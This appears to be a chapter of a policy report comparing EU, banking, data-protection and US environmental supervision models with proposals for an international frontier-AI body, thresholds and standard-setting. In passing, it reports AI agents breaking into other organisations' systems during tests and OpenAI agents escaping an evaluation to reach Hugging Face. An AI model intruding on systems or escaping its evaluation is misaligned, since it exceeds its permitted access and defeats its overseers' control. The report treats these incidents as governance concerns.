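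The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests were about the security and external evaluation of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

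In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says formal investigations could open in December or January. So far the Commission has only sent requests and assessed the answers. It may face a dispute over whether the Act applies, because some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Any investigation would be politically risky too, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

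In July 2026 the EU centralised more of its AI supervision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the AI Office solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. Member states kept responsibility for such systems in several sensitive or specialised fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, finance and the courts. The office also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had described the Commission's original proposal as further centralisation. Parliament passed the amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial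 intelligence* (2026).

A national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the office's supervision can ask the office to act. The office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it declines, but the national authority cannot take over the case.

The office also depends on member states for its inspections of these systems. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records and seal rooms, but if the company resists, the national authority must help and may call the police. Where national law requires a warrant, the judge may check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the office's decision. These powers apply only to premises inside the EU, so inspectors cannot use them to enter a laboratory in San Francisco.

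The EU budget pays for the office. The European Union's Omnibus requires that the office have adequate resources but doesn't name a sum, and it lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on these systems. The fines go into the general EU budget, so the office does not profit from imposing them.

Member states have been slow to set up national supervision. A European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, found that only eight had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority was their single contact point. The deadline was August 2025. Delays in setting up national supervision were among the reasons for the Omnibus, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

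### Banks in the euro area

After a financial crisis in which national supervisors were often slow to expose weak banks, euro-area governments created a system in which a central authority can take over bank supervision from national ones. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the "significant" banks, now around 110, which hold more than four fifths of the area's banking assets. A bank usually counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, but it can also qualify because of its importance to one country's economy. National authorities supervise roughly 1,900 smaller banks. The EU legislature writes the main rules for both groups.

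The ECB is responsible for making the whole supervisory system work consistently, including the supervision of small banks. It can take over direct supervision of any small bank if it considers this necessary to ensure high standards. It also grants and withdraws the licences of both large and small banks. The ECB (2026) reports each year on its direct supervision and its oversight of the smaller banks. Joint teams of ECB and national staff do the daily work on large banks, so the system still uses national expertise.

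A German case shows how firmly EU banking law favours central supervision. L-Bank, a public development bank, argued that national supervision was sufficient because it was a low-risk institution. The EU's General Court rejected this in 2017 because L-Bank had not shown that national supervision would better achieve the regulation's aims, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2019. The legislature had already decided that large banks needed central supervision, so the burden of proof fell on the bank that wanted an exception, whereas subsidiarity usually places it on the higher level.

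Banks pay an annual fee for the ECB's supervision, as the ECB's *Supervisory fees* explains. The ECB reports that the fees came to €690.0 million in 2025, of which significant banks paid €659.1 million and smaller ones €30.9 million. The average significant bank paid about €6 million. The ECB divides 10 percent of the significant banks' total equally among them and charges the rest according to each bank's size and risk. It can collect the money because no bank can operate in the euro area without a licence.

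Central supervision still leaves gaps where the central body lacks legal authority. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused the Latvian bank ABLV of money laundering and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The ECB had supervised ABLV's finances, but national authorities were still responsible for enforcing money-laundering rules. The EU has since created a separate anti-money-laundering authority. A body with authority over model testing alone could similarly miss dangers, such as poor security at the data centres where the models run.

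### Personal data and the lead authority

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no central supervisor like the ECB. The Council of the European Union (2025) describes its enforcement as decentralised, with national authorities trying to reach consensus on cross-border cases. A company deals mainly with one lead authority. The location of the company's main establishment determines which authority leads (IAPP, *EU lawmakers announce deal on cross border GDPR enforcement procedures*). If other authorities object to the lead authority's draft decision and they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, decides by vote. Each government pays for its own national authority.

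Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, and Amazon's is in Luxembourg. A few small authorities therefore received cases that affected people throughout the EU. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that Ireland had left 98 percent of the major cases referred to it unresolved, a figure the Irish regulator disputed. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes the delays to differences between national procedures. Ireland's incentives may also have mattered, since it gains jobs and tax revenue from the companies it regulates.

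In two large cases the Board forced the Irish authority to be stricter. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million after the Board's decision in 2021. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring data to the United States, after the Board intervened against a draft decision that included no fine. Ireland has still issued most of the largest GDPR fines, so these cases are better evidence that the Board's vote matters than that Ireland never acts.

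A company can also change its supervisor by opening an office. When the Italian authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act against it separately. After OpenAI set up its European base in Dublin, the Irish authority became its lead authority.

A reform meant to speed up cross-border GDPR cases appeared in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*. CADE Project's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* reports that simple cases must end within 12 months, lead authorities must share summaries earlier, and authorities can close a complaint if the company has ended the breach and the complainant does not object. Ordinary cases must end within 15 months, and complex ones can take up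 to 12 months more. The rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*. The reform does not change the choice of lead authority or the national funding.

### Air pollution in the United States

Under the US Clean Air Act, the federal government sets the goals and the states choose most of the means. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common pollutants. Each state then has up to three years to submit a plan for meeting a new limit. Once the EPA approves the plan, both federal and state authorities can enforce it. If a state submits no plan or an inadequate one, the EPA must impose a federal plan within two years unless the state corrects the problem first.

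Under the US Clean Air Act, states may set stricter limits for factories and power stations than the federal minimum. For new cars, the Act generally requires one national standard, because manufacturers sell the same cars across the country. California can set stricter car standards if the EPA agrees, and other states may adopt them. Frontier AI models are more like cars than factories in this respect, since a developer usually releases one model for many markets.

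State budgets, federal grants and fees from large polluters fund air pollution regulation in the United States. The EPA may cover up to three fifths of the cost of a state's air programme. The federal government can withhold some highway money from a state whose air quality plan remains inadequate.

The US Congress cannot order the states to regulate. In *New York v. United States* (1992) and *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not force state legislatures or officials to carry out a federal programme. The Clean Air Act complies with this rule because a state can refuse, in which case the EPA does the work itself. Congress can also use funding to influence the states, but only within limits. In 2012 the Court held that Congress could not threaten to withdraw all of a state's existing Medicaid funding if it declined to expand Medicaid, because the sum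 was so large that states had no real choice.

The federal fallback can be slow. The EPA tightened its ozone limit in 2015. In 2023 it rejected 21 states' plans to stop ozone pollution from drifting into neighbouring states and issued a federal plan for 23 states. In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it. The federal government had acted because of these spillovers, but nine years after tightening the limit, the EPA had not brought them under control, even though it had its own staff and could go to court.

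The Clean Air Act can also override state laws. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), a federal court in 2026 struck down a New York law that demanded $75 billion from energy producers for past emissions. The court held that the Act was the exclusive framework for interstate air pollution.

### The dispute over American state AI laws

American lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law displaces state law in this way. As of early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empts state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The same article cites an industry group's count, in which 131 of 1,134 state AI bills became law in 2025.

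The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a statute. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and excluded states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a federal scheme overrides state laws that conflict with it. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override state AI laws.

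Some states backed down before any court had ruled on the question. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original. In Utah, a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

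Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that create nude images of real people. The ban took effect in August 2026, and xAI sued with the Justice Department's support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and the company has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The suit relies on freedom of speech, so it may not settle who has the power to regulate AI.

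Proposals in Congress have moved from a freeze on state laws towards a federal minimum standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their FRONTIER Act of July covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, external audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

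The proposed division resembles the one that Oates's theory suggests. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, would have the federal government regulate catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. In the same debate, the industry representative Matt Schruers objected that differing rules are costly for companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection is weaker for frontier models, because few small companies build them. Under a minimum standard, someone must also judge whether a state's rule is stricter or merely different, which would be harder between countries that share no court.

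### What an international body could copy

The EU has no army and relies on national police to force entry to premises. It also depends mostly on its members for revenue. Its decisions still have force because national courts generally apply EU law, even against their own governments, and because states want to remain in the common market. A worldwide AI body would also have no army, and it would have neither of these advantages, so a fine it imposed on a developer would be worth little unless the courts of the host state, or of another country where the developer had assets, agreed to enforce it.

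For similar reasons, the ECB's power to take over supervision would not transfer to an international body. Such a body could state publicly that American or Chinese supervision was inadequate, but it could not send inspectors to a developer in either country without that government's consent. The EPA's fallback plans also need federal officials and courts that can act inside a US state. The EU can order its members to set up authorities. The US federal government cannot give the states such orders, but it can act through its own agencies. An international body would start with neither power, so it would depend on duties that countries accept by treaty and write into their own law.

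A division by size is easier to copy. There are even fewer frontier developers than significant banks, so a common evaluator could examine the most capable models while national institutes tested the rest. Joint teams like the ECB's would continue to draw on the institutes' experience. States could also let experts adjust the threshold for frontier models, and each change would take effect unless enough governments objected within a fixed period. None of this requires a court, though access to the models would still depend on their host states.

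The GDPR is probably the best guide to how a worldwide arrangement would work at first, because the host state would lead by default. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so cases would be even more concentrated than they were in Ireland. States could agree on deadlines, early case summaries and a right to comment on draft decisions. These measures would expose delays, but comments alone would probably achieve less than the binding votes that raised the fines on WhatsApp and Meta.

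Fees also require some power to make companies pay. An international body could not refuse a developer a licence, so host states or authorities in large markets such as the EU would have to collect the fees for it. Conditional grants are simpler because the payer can stop paying without going to court. Such grants could influence a government that wants help to build a national institute, but not the United States or China, which can easily pay for their own.

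## What have proposals for an international AI body left to states?

Under all the detailed proposals for an international AI body, states would punish companies, and under most they would also license models. The proposals differ mainly in whether the body would check how well governments regulate, inspect companies and data centres itself, or only connect the national institutes. Neither the United States nor China signed the September Call, so each design has to work without one or both of them, at least for a time.

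### Certifying states instead of companies

In jurisdictional certification, the international body approves a state's regulatory system and the state regulates its own firms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea in detail, borrowing from audits of states in aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. Its proposed International AI Organization would write minimum standards with national regulators, then examine whether each country's law contains the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. The scheme would not cover models that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services.

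A certified state would require developers and data centres to hold licences. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The developer would also need a general company licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who train frontier models. The home state would impose penalties for violations.

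The scheme uses trade restrictions to get governments to join. Certified states would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. In a stronger version, a state has to write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. This makes punishing violators the default. Governments usually hope that another will make the effort to punish a violator, but here they would have to organise a change in the rules to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues concede, however, that if a key market left, others might follow until the arrangement collapsed. They think the restrictions would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization, which allows measures necessary to protect life and health if no milder measure is reasonably available.

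Small states could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them, but would still impose any penalties themselves. This would save them the cost of building an agency and keeping it up to date. It is Oates's argument from economies of scale, applied only where a government asks for help.

Large host states would supervise their own developers, so the companies' secrets would stay in the country. This makes the scheme easier for those states to accept, but some standards are hard to write without the secrets. Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A threshold based on computation would then be ten times too high, and the developer's government might not want its rivals to know why. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reasons, though they admit that such a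 recommendation might be less persuasive.

Certification also applies to a whole country, which makes it poorly suited to single cases. If an American regulator mishandled one dangerous model, the organisation could only threaten to withdraw the country's certificate, which would hurt careful developers as much as the careless one. Few governments would want to go that far. The EU's data protection authorities, by contrast, could intervene in a single case, as they did when they made Ireland raise its fine for WhatsApp. An AI body would probably need some intermediate step, like the "grey list" that the international task force on money laundering keeps alongside its black list.

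### Inspecting companies and controlling chips

A middle course is for an international body to audit states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes monitoring that ranges from self-reporting by states to inspections of large data centres. Its proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization could work anywhere in this range, but agreement gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. The eight functions the paper lists for international bodies include safety research and control over chips, but not punishing companies.

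The paper's other three models would not regulate anyone. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, much as the UN's panel of 40 experts now does. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, though it might draw them away from developers' safety teams. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI for countries that the market serves badly, with money from member states and development programmes. Governments could offer access to the Collaborative's technology as a reward for adopting stricter rules, but a system valuable enough to serve as a reward may also be dangerous to share.

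Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes furthest towards inspection. He starts with national rules that tighten over time. Developers would first notify their government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need permission to begin. Regulators could also decide whether a risky model may go on sale. An International AI Agency would harmonise these rules and monitor companies and data centres directly, at first by remote technical means and perhaps later through visits.

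Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to give states a reason to cooperate. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed the agency's checks. The agreement needs few members, because the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of chips. Stockpiling would not help an excluded state for long, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. In the two-country example, the lenient country lost by signing and needed a payment to join. Under Belfield's agreement, the threat of losing its chip supply if it refused could replace that payment.

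All of this assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield says his case would be much weaker if it did not. Even if the assumption holds, controls on chips do little about older capabilities. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, performance that takes a $100 million training run now would cost about $1 million in four years. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in training after the main run. He would therefore regulate each developer as a whole, including its internal practices, instead of each model.

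Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project in which the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies would train frontier models together, at a cost that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the joint project first on five (including safety and legitimacy), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and they don't account for the conflict of interest the governments would have in supervising a developer they had funded.

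### The companies' call for a power to slow down

In 2026, two of the leading AI developers asked for an international body. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wanted an organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, citing internal evidence that AI models were becoming able to train their successors.

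A slowdown is more ambitious than certification, because a certified country could still develop AI as fast as it liked. In Barrett's terms, a slowdown is mutual restraint, and it achieves little unless every leading developer takes part. Gizmodo reports no details about who would decide on a slowdown, check it or punish a company that ignored it.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and calling for a body that does not exist commits them to nothing. Still, a developer that wants to slow down but fears its rivals has good reason to want a rule that binds them all. The Paris Call, which both companies signed in November, leaves safety standards to national authorities and so falls well short of a shared power to slow development.

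### Using the markets of middle powers

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries to act on AI safety without waiting for the United States or China. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would agree on common safety requirements. A developer would get access to their combined markets only if it accepted independent audits and testing before release. The governments would also share testing facilities, pool money for safety institutes and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on "red lines" for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

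Much of this needs no new international body, because each government would apply the requirements under its own law. The EU and South Korea already have binding evaluation requirements for developers, but most other members of such a coalition would probably have to pass laws first.

Support for the idea may also be weaker than it appears. PYMNTS reports that more than 30 leaders have endorsed the September Call, but a count from late November was still twenty-two, and India and Japan did not sign at launch. Each member would also be tempted to keep a popular model on sale while the others excluded it, because its own businesses would gain an advantage and it would still benefit if the others' pressure made the developer improve the model.

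Testing before release would come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July escaped during an evaluation, which involved no sale. A coalition could punish the developer afterwards by barring it from members' markets, but only the host state could have supervised the test. The licences Trager and colleagues propose would cover this stage because they apply to development as well as sales.

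### The case against a central body

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the September Call's demands for testing and independent evaluation but has doubts about a new international institution. He thinks governments first need their own experts, because otherwise they depend on the companies they regulate for the evidence to regulate them. His example is internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, countries, companies and universities set up separate incident-response teams. From 1990, the forum FIRST connected these teams without taking charge of them.

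Komaitis proposes a network of AI institutes that would test models locally and share their methods and warnings. He argues that a researcher in Nairobi may notice a risk in a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. He does not expect every country to have a laboratory for frontier models, but he wants common standards, secure channels for sensitive information, accreditation of institutes and agreed ways to get access to models. Somebody would have to run the accreditation, so even this network would have some central tasks.

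The comparison with the internet is weaker for enforcement, because an incident-response team usually works for the organisation whose network it protects, while an AI institute has to ask a company for access to its model. Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. A network of institutes could make tests better and easier to compare, but it would not give any institute the power to require a test.

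Another alternative is many overlapping bodies, which Klein and Patrick predict. The argument for planning it this way is that different jobs need different members. A scientific panel is more credible if it includes every region, whereas governments will share knowledge of dangerous capabilities only with states they trust. Trager and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they expect separate agreements on military AI and would let allied states add stricter rules to a global minimum. But the bodies could weaken each other. For example, an international certificate would be worth less if a leading state insisted on monitoring foreign developers itself before trading with their countries.

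Ball proposes a system that can start within one country. The government would authorise several private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The private bodies would be privately funded and would compete on cost, methods and standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Ball argues that ordinary regulators adapt too slowly to AI. He also expects companies to share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them. He sees shortcomings in international governance while AI is changing so quickly, though he does not dismiss it.

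The plan's main incentive depends on developers' fear of being sued. Ball himself notes that almost all such cases in the United States end in dismissal or a settlement, so a developer might reasonably risk a lawsuit. A second difficulty is that the certifiers would answer to the government that authorised them, so people in other countries would have no say over models that could harm them.

The US government has so far stayed out of international commitments on frontier AI, including the September Call and the Paris Call. A serious argument for this position is that if American developers observed a limit and Chinese developers secretly ignored it, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Belfield, who wants an international agency, also warns against holding democratic allies back with safeguards that others ignore.

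This objection would be much weaker if states could verify each other's compliance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes large training runs as comparatively easy to track because they need so much computing power. But inspections might reveal state secrets, and negotiations over verification often fail. Washington does not object to state control as such, since it restricts exports of advanced chips and issued the June directive to Anthropic. An American government might therefore accept common standards that it enforces itself long before it accepts foreign inspectors.

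### If China or the United States stays out

Belfield expects his agency to begin without China because of the general rivalry with the United States, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The allies could still use the chip supply to pressure China, but nobody knows for how long. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. Ball considers China's independence in chipmaking inevitable and thinks the controls have made China invest more heavily in reaching it. If he is right, an agency without China has limited time to offer terms that China would accept.

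Those terms would probably have to be different. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), drafted by experts from mainly Chinese institutions, calls for a platform under the United Nations that could set standards and have some authority to oversee them. States would take on duties gradually through conventions. The paper criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques", and Belfield's plan fits that description fairly well. The drafters do not speak for the Chinese government. But one of the project's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the certification proposal by Trager and colleagues, so Chinese and Western experts may disagree less about common standards than about trade pressure.

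Certification could also begin without China, and Trager and colleagues allow for a small founding group. Members would keep Chinese AI out of their official supply chains, but they could not easily stop people from downloading a model whose weights are public. A small group can decide quickly, although *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that it may have more trouble recruiting other countries later. China's absence would most weaken the slowdown that OpenAI describes, because American developers would have little reason to wait while Chinese ones caught up.

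An American refusal would damage most of these plans more. Certified states would have to reject products that contain American AI, and many would probably give up their certificates instead. Belfield's chip agreement depends on American chip designers, and his joint project is American-led. He considers whether allies could build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

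LaForge and Orr's plan is meant for this situation. American developers want to sell abroad, so they might accept tests that their own government does not require. But other countries also depend on American models, so a coalition that threatened to exclude those models would have to be ready to manage without them. The EU is the member most likely to carry out such a threat, because it already has the necessary law and a large market.

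Komaitis's network would lose less than the other international plans. UK AISI's access agreements are with the companies, so it could keep testing American models unless Washington forbade it. Ball's certifiers need no foreign government, but they would have no authority over the American developers that matter most without American legislation, and none over Chinese developers even with it.

In the table, "blank" marks a job that a proposal gives to nobody, "inferred" marks an answer that follows from the rest of the proposal, and "not reported" marks a point that press coverage does not mention. The proposals leave payment blank more often than any other job.

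| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who tests or checks | Who sanctions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | The international body sets minimum standards; states legislate | Companies or outside evaluators test models under national supervision; the body audits states | States punish companies and restrict trade with uncertified states | Aligned states could fund its creation; running costs blank |
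| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The organisation sets standards; states adopt them | Possibly the organisation | States, possibly through import restrictions | Blank |
| International AI Agency with chip agreement and joint project | The agency sets standards; states legislate | National institutes test models; the agency monitors companies and data centres | States, through penalties and by withholding chips | Agency blank; governments and companies fund the joint project |
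| OpenAI's organisation for coordinated action | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Middle-power market access | Participating governments, jointly | Shared facilities and independent auditors | Each government, by closing its market | Participating governments pool resources |
| Network of institutes | Governments, using common technical standards | National and regional institutes | National governments (inferred) | National budgets (inferred) |
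| Private certification | Private bodies that the government authorises | The same private bodies | Courts, if a developer has no protection from lawsuits | Private funders |

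## Who should set the standards and test against them?

Most proposals for an international AI body would let it write minimum standards, but few explain how it would adopt a standard or how quickly it could change one. Speed matters because a limit written for this year's models may not cover next year's. Organisations for aviation, shipping and weapons control can change technical rules without renegotiating a treaty. They have also had to decide how far to trust each country's own inspections.

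### How other organisations change their rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the common safety rules for international flights. Expert panels draft a standard, governments comment on it, and a council of 36 states adopts it by a two-thirds majority. The standard takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. The process takes about two years on average from first proposal to adoption.

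A state that cannot or will not follow an ICAO standard must tell the organisation how its own rules differ, within 60 days if the standard is an amendment to an existing one. Member states must recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots, but only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A state whose rules fall short therefore risks having its planes turned away. Even so, many states report their differences late or not at all.

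The International Maritime Organization (IMO) once needed the express consent of two thirds of a treaty's parties before an amendment took effect. Amendments to its main safety convention from 1966 to 1973 never took effect because governments were slow to accept them. Under the 1974 version of the convention, an amendment that passes by a two-thirds vote in the IMO's safety committee counts as accepted on a set date at least a year later, unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. It enters into force six months after acceptance, except for the states that objected. After the attacks of September 2001, the IMO used this procedure, known as tacit acceptance, for port security rules that it adopted in December 2002 and that took effect in July 2004.

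Tacit acceptance shortens only the stage after the vote. In October 2025 the IMO's members were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened governments that supported the charge with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals that states must declare is probably the closest existing thing to a list of dangerous AI capabilities. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change binds all members 180 days later. A single objection sends the matter to a conference of all members. The members added the Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after an attack with one of them in the English city of Salisbury.

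| Rule | Who adopts a change | What stops it | Shortest time to take effect | Can a state depart from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | Council of 36 states, by two thirds | Disapproval by a majority of members | 3 months after adoption | Yes, if it reports the difference |
| IMO safety amendment | Safety committee, by two thirds | Objections from over a third of parties, or from half the world's tonnage | 18 months after adoption | Yes, if it objects in time |
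| List of chemicals | Executive council recommends; silence approves | One objection, which sends it to the full conference | About 9 months after the recommendation | No |
| EU computation threshold | European Commission | Objection by the Parliament or the Council | About 3 months after adoption | No |

An AI body could weight objections by computing power, as the International Maritime Organization weights them by tonnage. This would probably let the United States block a standard alone. Such a veto would make little practical difference, because American developers would be unlikely to follow a threshold that their government had rejected.

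An AI body could let states depart from its test methods if they report the difference, as ICAO does for aviation standards, but it could not allow this for the duties to notify others of a model and to test it. If Japan used its own criteria to score a test of harmful advice in Japanese and reported the difference, no other country would be worse off. But if a host state used the same process to opt out of testing, the standard would no longer cover the models it was written for.

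### Thresholds that go out of date

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which some duty begins. One example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so most proposals use training computation as a first filter. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed treaty thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold range. The highest equals the EU's present threshold.

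Setting the threshold is difficult partly because two trends push it in opposite directions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow eightfold in the 18 months that an IMO amendment takes, and a threshold meant to cover only frontier systems would have to rise with them.

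The computation needed for a given ability falls over time. If it falls tenfold every two years, a dangerous ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ in 18 months' time. A threshold meant to catch that ability would have to come down by more than four fifths. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on the threshold's purpose before they negotiate the number.

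Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for states to review the threshold at a yearly meeting in Geneva. They also report that other researchers recommend revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months". No treaty conference could revise them that often. Even the EU, which can act fairly quickly, has no formula for updating its threshold, as Ansari notes.

Another approach is to define frontier AI by what it can do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the same mainly Chinese programme that proposed a UN platform in 2025, uses no fixed computation figure. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. This avoids the need to measure computation, but the standard then depends on the quality of the tests. According to Scholefield and colleagues, UK AISI itself has said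 that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite an argument that a model is probably safe in one respect if it fails a test of dangerous knowledge, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice to make a weapon, so a high score is a better reason for further tests than for a ban.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) would leave the question of how much risk is acceptable outside the institutes' work because it is political. States could decide in a treaty which harms matter and how much risk they accept, and review this every few years. A technical committee drawn from the national institutes could then translate their decision into specific amounts of computation and test scores. The committee's changes to these numbers could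 take effect after 60 days unless, say, a third of the states objected.

The committee might make political decisions and call them technical. Raising a threshold tenfold exempts companies from their duties, whatever the reason. States could limit this risk by capping how far the committee may change a threshold in one year without a vote. In an emergency, the committee could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would expire after six months unless states confirmed it.

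### How inspectors use a country's own records

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) builds on states' own records when it checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard agreement, a state must run an accounting system for all its nuclear material. Plant operators record what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and the national authority reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these reports with the operators' books. They also count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras between visits. Because the recorded and measured amounts should match, inspectors can detect a loss without constantly watching the plant.

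A state's nuclear accounts cover only what it declares. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. In states that choose to accept it, inspectors have access to more places and can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

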